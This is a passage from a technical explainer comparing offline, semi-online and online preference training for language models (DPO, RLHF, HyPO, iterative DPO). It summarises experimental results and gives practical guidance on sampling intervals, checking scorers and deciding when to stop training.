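Swamy and colleagues first prove that the gap should not exist under certain assumptions. If the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's implicit reward, and training finds the best fit in both cases, then RLHF and DPO have the same set of best policies, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the best of all possible policies. The two sets match because the RL step turns the fitted reward into a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and that constant does not affect how well the policy fits the preference labels.

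The two methods therefore have the same weakness. If the data compare only A and B, a reward model that scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 5.1 fits the labels as well as the true rewards do. With β = 1, the optimal policy for that reward model is the C-heavy policy, which answers C 90% of the time. Song and colleagues' coverage theorem gives RLHF an advantage because it limits how high the reward model can score C.

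#### One round of new samples

To see where practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for every run, so a better loss can't explain differences between them. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model selected the best and worst. They then trained the policy on these pairs with the same DPO settings. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones, as reported in a later version of the paper.

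| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on new samples from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new samples from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

More training steps do not explain the difference. The run on new samples from the fine-tuned model took the same number of steps as one pass of offline DPO, and the last run took the same number as two passes. Bias in GPT-4o is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the online policies did better on an objective that combines the likelihood of the human labels with a KL penalty.

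These runs were less online than their name suggests, because the model generated all its samples before training on them. Each run was therefore a single round of semi-online training. The runs test the value of new samples from the initial policy, whereas Tang and colleagues drew new samples at every step.

#### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all other routes, while learning a policy directly from comparisons requires evidence about the best direction in every cell.

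The same difference arises in text because a policy has to choose each token before the ending is written. Suppose the starting model opens with X or Y equally often, and a good ending follows X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time. Good endings have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, so the reward model only has to tell good endings from the rest. The ideal policy also has to account for the value of each opening, which with β = 1 is log(0.9 × e + 0.1) = 0.93 for X and 0.16 for Y. Those values depend on what the starting model tends to write next as well as on the reward.

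On this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward function that fits the labels, then uses RL to compute a policy for it. It effectively chooses only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO needs more data because it chooses among all policies, including many that fit the labels but correspond to no simple reward. This conclusion differs from the theorem's but doesn't contradict it, because a neural network that could represent any reward function still tends to learn simple ones first.

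Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a larger one did no better. They also found that explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same pairs.

Two further experiments used tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and a round of new samples raised the offline DPO policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one that the model cannot see. A judge would practically have to memorize the human summaries, and a model that had memorized them could write them out. New samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass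 of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them better, and a theory based on coverage would also predict a small gap. A reward model that isn't given the human summary will predict ROUGE-L poorly, and online training with a poor reward model should gain little under any theory.

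### Weighing the explanations

If fresh sampling is valuable in itself, a policy should do worse when it trains on the same responses and labels out of order. Tang and colleagues found this for IPO when they shuffled the data. Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because both runs used the same reward model, so an easier-to-learn judge cannot explain the gap between them. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the model generated samples, the win rate barely improved.

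The result with extra prompts is also evidence against a related idea, that online training has an easier optimization problem. According to Swamy and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that offline training has more poor solutions to escape. Redundant samples might help with this, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku puzzle easier even when they aren't needed to determine the answer. But then three times as many samples should have helped noticeably, and they didn't. That paper's comparison also used different losses, DPO offline and PPO online.

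Offline methods may let the policy drift from the reference because they measure the policy's probabilities only on stored responses. This weak regularization can ruin an individual run, as the C-heavy policy shows, but it doesn't explain the usual gap between offline and online training. If it were the main cause, a KL penalty on fresh samples would close the gap, but HyPO, which adds one to DPO, still does worse than online RLHF. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the gap also remains when policies have the same KL divergence from the starting model. SimPO, which has no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.

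If a judge is easier to learn than a policy, giving an offline policy the judgements of an explicit preference model should help. Zhang and colleagues report that it did in their distillation experiments, where their method outperformed other offline methods and performed comparably to iterative DPO. However, Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through graphs is evidence against the idea, because the DPO policy recognized correct routes as well as an explicit reward model did.

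One of Swamy and colleagues' own results also fits poorly with their explanation. They replaced the human dataset with summaries from the fine-tuned model, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of new samples from that same model, scored by the reward model, then gave about the same win rate as offline DPO. If the benefit came from the reward model, it should have appeared here too. Sampling again from the model that produced the stored responses didn't help, but new samples from the finished offline policy did improve it further, as they had before. Offline DPO had some advantage in this comparison, because its labels came from the same GPT-4o that judged the results.

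Some of these findings may differ because the best responses lie within the preference data in some cases and outside it in others. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods have the advantage when the responses the reward model scores highest lie outside the preference data. Tang and colleagues report that the same work found no clear gain when those responses lay within the data. The size of the gap between online and offline methods would then depend on the dataset, which agrees with the results on Chat Arena.

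An explicit judge and repeated sampling each seem to contribute, since no single cause explains all of this evidence. A trainer can use a judge without repeated sampling by having it relabel the stored pairs.

### When the reward model is the weak part

A reward model helps only if it is good enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method should perform better when one of the models cannot represent what it has to learn. They assume unlimited preference data on responses from the reference policy and perfect optimization, and they measure performance by true reward minus the KL penalty.

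| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the policy model is limited, RLHF trains toward the best policy that model can represent, while DPO trains toward the one that best explains the preference labels, which can be a different policy. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong target, and DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a reward model. When both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats both.

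They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The DPO runs in this test were online and used labels from the true reward, so the results support the theory about weak reward models but don't show that offline training can beat RLHF with a weak reward model in practice.

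A reward model can also have an advantage when data is limited. Suppose the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n preference pairs, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k × log d / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward cannot shrink faster than d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 69 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. DPO cannot ignore the irrelevant features because the values it needs for early tokens depend on both the reward and what the starting model tends to generate.

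The proof covers only two-token responses, and it needs a method of finding the relevant features that would be impractical on a large scale. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, but its proven error, √(k × log d / n), is no better than DPO's on datasets large enough for the DPO limit to apply. Their experiment gives more direct support, because an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did from 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, most clearly with the fewest pairs. A small preference dataset is therefore a reason to fit a reward model, even if the trainer will use it only on stored responses.

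### What the policy forgets

A policy that improves on a new task can lose earlier abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting online RL and supervised fine-tuning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7B robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that did equally well on the new task. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

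RL left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lost some of them to reach the same performance on the new task. The difference was greatest in mathematics. Forgetting correlated with the forward KL divergence, KL(reference || policy), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small experiment with images of digits, it explained 96%, while changes in the network's weights explained much less.

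The earlier example with three responses shows why on-policy training might stay closer to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only B is wrong. The nearest policy that is always correct answers A 83% of the time and C 17%, with a reverse KL divergence of 0.51. A policy fine-tuned on demonstrations that all use C is also always correct, but its reverse KL divergence is 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with success-or-failure rewards ends at the nearest correct policy. Their proof concerns reverse KL divergence, although forward KL divergence predicted forgetting slightly better in the digit experiment.

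Two features of RL could explain why it forgets less. It trains on its own samples, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Lai, Zhao and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL forgets less, and they attribute this to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions with four methods.

| Method | Source of responses | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
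|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own correct answers | Current policy | No | Low |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside sources | No | High |

The source of the responses made the difference, but the outside responses may have done harm because they were unlike the model's own, not because they were stored. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, and fine-tuning on those caused even less forgetting than RL. Fine-tuning on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. An offline run on responses close to the starting model's own might therefore cause little forgetting, but the language-model experiments tested neither such a run nor DPO with a reference policy. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the relation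 holds for the largest models, and that they cannot explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

Forgetting is easy to monitor in an offline run because measuring the forward KL divergence requires only samples from the starting model, which the trainer can generate once and reuse at every checkpoint. The trainer still needs to test important old abilities, because the curve left 29% of the variation among language models unexplained.

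### Making the decision

#### Conditions that can rule out online training

The trainer should first consider whether bad trial outputs could do harm, because that harm may outweigh any gain in average quality. A chatbot's bad answer does no damage if it goes only to a reward model. In medicine, though, a trial can injure a patient, and an agent with access to real accounts can lose money or delete files. A simulator or an isolated copy of the system allows safe trials, but only if the agent's actions can't affect anything outside it and it responds as the real system would. If neither is available, the trainer should stay offline, use a cautious method and have people check the policy's proposed actions before it carries any out.

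Online training also needs a scorer that is reliable on the policy's own outputs. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, so accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset overestimates accuracy on the policy's outputs. A better test is to have people compare about 300 pairs of outputs from the current policy and count how often the scorer agrees with them. An agreement rate of 70% on 300 pairs has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. A rate near 50% means that online training would mostly reward noise and could leave the policy worse than when it started, as in Zhang and colleagues' test with flipped labels. The trainer should repeat the test during a long run, because even a good result stops being valid as the policy changes.

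#### Conditions that affect the likely gain

Offline training is most likely to be enough when the dataset contains the kinds of response the trainer wants and the starting model could plausibly have written them. It is less likely to be enough when another model wrote the data, or when the best possible responses would be better than any in the dataset.

A small trial can show whether online training would improve the policy further. The trainer samples 25 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the offline-trained policy and selects the highest-scoring response in each group. People then compare these with responses picked at random. If the highest-scoring responses clearly win, the policy can already write better responses than it usually does, and online training can make them more common. If they don't, the scores may not identify the better responses, or the policy may not produce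 any. If the policy doesn't produce any, new demonstrations would probably help more than online training.

Task length matters because a longer task gives the policy more chances to reach situations that the data lack. The contrast between full summaries and two-word summaries is consistent with this, though it has more than one explanation. Swamy and colleagues expect an even larger gap for long conversations and for agents that use tools, but did not test this. A trainer with a short, single-answer task can reasonably try offline training first. For an agent that takes dozens of steps, a good result on stored logs is weak evidence, and building a safe trial environment is worth more effort.

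#### What the samples cost

The computation and time needed for sampling vary widely between tasks. Sampling 25 responses for each of 40,000 prompts produces a million responses. If each is a 200-token chat answer, the total is 200 million tokens, which is routine for a well-equipped laboratory. If each is a ten-minute run of an agent on its own machine, the total is about 19 years of machine time, or about a week on 1,000 machines. Most projects could not collect human labels for a million responses, so whether sampling is practical also depends on whether a program or a reward model can do the scoring.

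When sampling takes a lot of compute, relabelling the stored pairs with a preference model, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a less demanding first step. A trainer who can collect some new samples should take them from the finished offline policy, since those were the ones that helped in Swamy and colleagues' test on data from the fine-tuned model.

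## Adding fresh samples in part

A project that lacks the resources for full online training may still be able to collect some new responses. It could collect them once before training, between rounds of training, or throughout training from a model that is a few updates old. The time and money this takes depend on how many responses the model generates, how many need scores, and how long training waits for them.

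### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses

The option that takes the least work requires no new responses. If the dataset's preferred responses are better than the starting model's own, the trainer fine-tunes the model on them and then runs DPO with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) prepared their policies this way in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, with three passes of fine-tuning before five of preference training.

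Fine-tuning on the preferred responses moves the policy towards the existing data rather than changing the data. It should lower the perplexity of the preferred responses, and the trainer can check whether the perplexity of the rejected ones falls too. It probably will if both came from the same source, because fine-tuning also teaches the policy that source's style. If the rejected responses came from a weaker model with its own typical mistakes, they may stay unlikely under the policy, and training on the pairs will then mostly correct mistakes that the policy wouldn't make.

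### One batch of new pairs

The starting model can also generate the responses used to train it. It writes several responses to each prompt, a scorer ranks them, and DPO trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses. Pan and colleagues describe this as a compromise with online methods, which need a judge throughout training. The offline run in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments used one such batch and gained 6.3 points on Math500.

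A single batch can need as many responses as online training. With 32,000 prompts and eight responses to each, the model writes 256,000, the same number as in one online pass through those prompts. The saving comes from generating them all at once, on whatever machines are free, and from reusing them in later passes.

The result depends heavily on the scorer. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing training pairs from a model's own responses, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about images. Choosing pairs by their outcome lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while scoring responses against a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7.

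A judge model scores each checklist item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the method takes the median of three judgements. A preferred response must get full credit on nearly all the essential items, and a rejected response must fail at least one of them or get only partial credit on two. Yu and colleagues argue that coarser signals miss differences in reasoning and in how well an answer fits the image. A model that reaches the right answer by misreading a chart would pass an outcome check, and training would reinforce the misreading.

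#### Rejection sampling

In the simplest version of rejection sampling, the trainer fine-tunes only on the best response to each prompt, so the policy learns nothing from the rejected responses.

A more exact version keeps some of the lower-scoring responses too. Lanchantin and colleagues mention a 2023 method that draws preference pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy. The starting model can supply such samples if the trainer accepts each response with probability

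exp( ( score − highest possible score ) / β ).

For responses A, B and C with β = 1, this method accepts A every time, B 37% of the time and C 14% of the time. The accepted responses are then 75.7% A, 22.3% B and 2.0% C, which exactly matches the RLHF optimum. About two-thirds of all samples pass. The method becomes wasteful when the best score is rare and β is small. For example, if typical responses score 3 below the best and β = 0.5, the trainer accepts only about one in 400 of them. Any errors in the scores also affect which responses are accepted.

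#### A research agent trained on one batch

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task in a set, and a judge model scored the attempts. They paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

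DPO on these pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure facts on the Chinese web, its score rose from 24.2% after fine-tuning to 26.6% after DPO. WebSailor-32B, a model four times as large that had online RL, scored slightly lower, at 25.5%. But most of the agent's ability came from the fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate stronger models.

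OffSeeker compares less favourably with online RL elsewhere in the same results. WebExplorer-8B, which also had online RL, scored 31.8% on BrowseComp-ZH and beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks. Online RL raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter version of WebSailor from 28.3% to 44.1%, a much larger gain than the 2.4 points OffSeeker got from DPO. RL slightly lowered the score of another agent, DeepDive-9B. These agents differ in data and tools, so the results don't isolate the effect of online training, but they do contradict a broad reading of OffSeeker's claim that agents can do without online RL.

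The case for a single batch is stronger on cost. In a trial of online RL, 50 updates took 20 to 30 minutes each and used about $350 of web searches. Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of their training at zero, but that leaves out the searches needed to make the data. At their assumed 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 records would cost about $500. The attempts behind the pairs would cost at least another $300. Other developers can reuse the published data for free, but every online run requires paying for new searches.

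Most developers of such agents still combine offline and online training. Of the eight other recent systems that *OffSeeker* lists, six used both, one used only online training, and one used only offline training.

### Fresh samples without scores

Song and colleagues designed HyPO for a trainer who can generate responses but has no reliable way to score them. Each update has two parts:

1. Take a batch of stored pairs and compute the DPO loss.
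2. Have the current policy answer some prompts, and use these answers to estimate KL(policy || reference).

The update improves the DPO loss and lowers λ times the KL estimate, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each fresh answer, the KL part changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to

−λ × log( policy probability / reference probability ).

Unlike the DPO loss, HyPO would penalize the C-heavy policy from earlier. Most of the policy's fresh answers would be C, for which the log-ratio is 2.2, so HyPO's update would lower C's probability. On the rare occasions when the policy answered A, the log-ratio would be −1.9, and the update would raise A's probability. Because nobody has scored C, the penalty would be the same even if C were the best possible response.

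Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three training runs per model. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. Over five passes through the data, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO, though it still drifted. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 49 means that the tokens the policy chose were, on average, about 2.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

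HyPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO needs no reward model, but it still generates text at every update, so training has to wait for generation much as it does in online methods. Someone who already has a good reward model would get more from the same samples by scoring them.

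### Repeating DPO in rounds

In iterative DPO, the improved policy generates a new set of scored pairs for each round, so each round can correct mistakes that appeared in the previous one. A single batch from the starting model cannot do this.

*SVSR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, refreshes its pairs at scheduled intervals in this way. A stronger model judges the answers, including how well the policy checked its own work, and the method drops pairs without a clear winner. *CoRe* (2026) describes a commercial video-search system that trains a language model to rewrite users' queries. The developers retrain the model every week, so each cycle must finish quickly. They build the pairs once per phase and train on them for one pass.

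*CoRe* gives two reasons for preferring this to GRPO. First, GRPO computes a gradient for every response generated, whereas the pairs include only the best and worst few. Training on the top two and bottom two of 16 responses, for example, would mean processing a quarter as many in the gradient step. Second, the developers can run all the scoring for a phase at quiet times, when it does not compete with the live search service for the same scoring model.

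At the start of each round, the trainer either keeps the original reference policy or replaces it with the latest policy. Replacing it each round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the ideal policy for A, B and C stays at (0.757, 0.223, 0.020) however many rounds there are. If the reference is replaced each round, the ideal policy after two rounds is (0.899, 0.097, 0.003), the same as after one round with β = 0.5. Ten such rounds would make the penalty ten times weaker. The trainer should therefore keep measuring the KL divergence from the original model, even when the loss no longer uses that model.

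### Refreshing the generator during training

Rounds can be so short that the generator changes many times within one pass through the data. In semi-online DPO, the trainer copies the policy's weights to the generator after every s updates, and setting s = 1 gives online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places the method's complexity between that of offline DPO and that of PPO, because it needs a reward model but not the value network that PPO trains.

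In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues tested several values of s, starting each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, they used problems from the NuminaMath collection and a program that checked the final answer. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, both chosen at random, and training skipped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. For instruction following, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8B reward model. The table shows accuracy for mathematics and length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, judged by GPT-4, for instruction following, with standard errors.

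| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 33.9 ± 0.6 | 23.7 ± 5.2 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 ± 1.6 | 36.4 ± 0.6 | 28.8 ± 7.0 | 53.2 ± 1.5 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 0.4 | 35.1 ± 5.3 | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 39.4 ± 0.5 | 31.4 ± 4.3 | 81.6 ± 1.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 ± 1.2 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 39.6 ± 0.5 | 32.9 ± 5.2 | 83.1 ± 1.0 |
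| Online GRPO | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 38.8 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 5.1 | 75.2 ± 1.2 |

Most of the gain came without full online training. On Math500, offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement, and refreshing the generator every 100 updates achieved all of it. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO achieved 46%, and refreshing every ten updates achieved 97%. In mathematics, the online and semi-online DPO runs are too close to rank. The standard errors for mathematics measure variation between sampled answers, not between repeated training runs. AMC23 is too noisy to distinguish even offline from online training.

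The paper reports inconsistent AlpacaEval scores from its second judge, GPT-4o. Its main results give 21.3% for the starting model and 60.1% for online DPO. A later comparison gives 32.0% and 62.8%, which the main results list under a different test, Arena-Hard. The uncertainties in that Arena-Hard column are also in the form the paper uses for AlpacaEval, so the two headings are probably swapped. If so, GPT-4o's AlpacaEval score was 39.4% for offline DPO and 61.1% for semi-online DPO with a refresh every ten updates. Either way, the semi-online run scores close to the online one.

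#### Why the same interval worked for only one task

Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but was too unstable for instruction following. One possible reason is that instruction following had much less data. Its 1,000 WildChat prompts lasted only 32 updates, so the policy trained on the same prompts about three times between refreshes, while the mathematics runs had about 260,000 problems. The reward may matter too, since a policy can exploit a reward model's errors for a whole interval before the generator's samples reflect it.

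The small prompt set may also have made the offline run look worse. Training lasted up to 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, and offline DPO had no new responses to learn from in the later passes. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, which limits this disadvantage.

#### Side effects of fresh samples

In mathematics, responses sometimes became so short that performance fell, especially when the reference policy stayed fixed. Updating the reference along with the generator reduced this risk, although in theory a moving reference loosens the penalty. In instruction following, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher, so the researchers corrected for length when choosing checkpoints.

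The policy's choice of tokens also became much less varied in the semi-online and online mathematics runs, and adding a reward for variety didn't reliably prevent this. The offline run's samples came from the unchanged starting model, so they could not have shown a change in the policy, even though the run seemed unaffected.

Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one worked about as well as using one random pair. Adding a likelihood term to the loss didn't help either, which Lanchantin and colleagues say is because the preferred responses' probabilities did not fall much in these runs. DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, made this less frequent.

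These experiments used one 8B model from 2024. They are good evidence that the generator need not match the policy at every update, but only weak evidence of how often to sync the two when training a larger model.

### When fresh pairs help less

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that fresh pairs from the current policy were three times as effective as stored pairs for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

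They explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has yet to learn what people prefer and benefits from diverse data. Its own responses may be so similar that pairs of them contain little of the contrast it needs. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality data. They tested the idea on five models with DPO and a version of SLiC, and they propose an algorithm for finding the boundary between the stages.

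This suggests using stored pairs first and fresh ones later. In Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments, training on the human dataset before a round of new samples helped the 1.4B model but not the 2.8B one. A trainer can test whether stored or fresh pairs work better for the current policy by training two copies of it for a few hundred updates, one on each kind of pair, and comparing their outputs.

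#### A scorer that has not seen such outputs

The other exception concerns the scorer. Afzali and colleagues used very small models to label preference data for larger policies. They trained a model of 125 or 500 million parameters on a fraction of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. Each pair then counted in the DPO loss in proportion to

2 × ( σ( score difference ) − 0.5 ).

A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.05, and one whose scores differ by 3 gets 0.91. In offline training with these weights and 20% of the human labels, the policy's outputs beat those of the fine-tuned starting model 70.3% of the time, according to a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO on all the human labels reached 69.7%.

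The researchers then used the same small scorer to label fresh responses in online DPO. The policy did substantially worse than one trained online with a dedicated reward model. They attribute this to distribution shift, because the scorer had learned only from stored pairs and the policy kept producing responses unlike them. The two scorers may also have differed in overall quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the absence of distribution shift among the strengths of online DPO, which is true of the policy's training data but not of its scorer.

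### Choosing the interval, checking the scorer and stopping

#### How often to refresh

A longer interval reduces the number of responses only if the trainer also reuses them, but it reduces waiting either way, because the generator can write the responses for all s updates at the same time. Suppose the slowest response in a batch takes 30 minutes, as a research agent's might, and an update takes one minute.

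| Interval | Time for 100 updates | Machines generating at once |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 52 hours | 1 group |
| s = 10 | 6.7 hours | 10 groups |
| s = 100 | 2.2 hours | 100 groups |

Raising the interval from 1 to 10 saves 45 hours. Raising it again to 100 saves less than five more and needs ten times as many machines. Waiting matters less for chat. If responses take ten seconds and an update takes 20, an interval of ten shortens the run only from 50 minutes to 35.

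On the available evidence, ten updates is a reasonable first interval when a reward model supplies the scores. When a program checks the answers and there are plenty of prompts, the trainer can start at 100. If the prompt set is small, the interval should be shorter than one pass through the prompts. The number of updates is only a rough guide, since ten large updates can change a policy more than 100 small ones.

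The distance between the policy and the generator at the end of each interval is a better guide to how long the interval should be. The trainer can estimate KL(generator || policy) without extra sampling by comparing the log-probabilities of the latest responses under the two models. If this distance grows from one interval to the next, or fresh outputs get worse just before each refresh, the interval is too long. Importance weights can partly correct for a short delay.

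#### When to refresh the scorer

Testing the scorer against 300 human comparisons of the current policy's outputs takes ten hours of labelling if each comparison takes two minutes. A run of 1,500 updates with s = 10 has 150 refreshes, so repeating the test at every refresh would be impractical. Five tests would take 50 hours. The first should come early, because a policy can change a lot in its first few hundred updates.

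If the scorer's agreement with people has fallen, the trainer should pause and retrain it on both the old and new comparisons. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the trainer should rescore stored responses before pairing them with new ones. If there is no budget for new labels, it is safer to stop refreshing the generator than to keep optimizing for a scorer that no longer matches human judgments.

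A program that checks answers doesn't need retraining, but it can still reward flawed responses, such as those that reach the correct final answer without valid reasoning. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring responses would reveal such flaws.

#### When to stop

The score used in training cannot show when to stop, because over-optimization raises it too. At each check, people or an independent judge should compare the newest checkpoint with the best earlier one. Even with 400 comparisons, a 52% win rate is too close to 50% to show progress. After two checks in a row without a clear gain, it is sensible to stop and return to the best checkpoint.

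Those comparisons should include tasks outside the training data. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, even though every sample was fresh. Training on both chat and math prompts from the start gave 57.3% on Math500 and also improved instruction following.

Fresh samples also become less useful as the policy gets better at solving its prompts. If it solves a problem half the time, eight attempts almost always include a correct and an incorrect solution to pair. At a 95% success rate, only a third of problems yield a pair, and at 99% only 8% do. Once most prompts yield no pair, using harder prompts will help training more than refreshing the generator more often.
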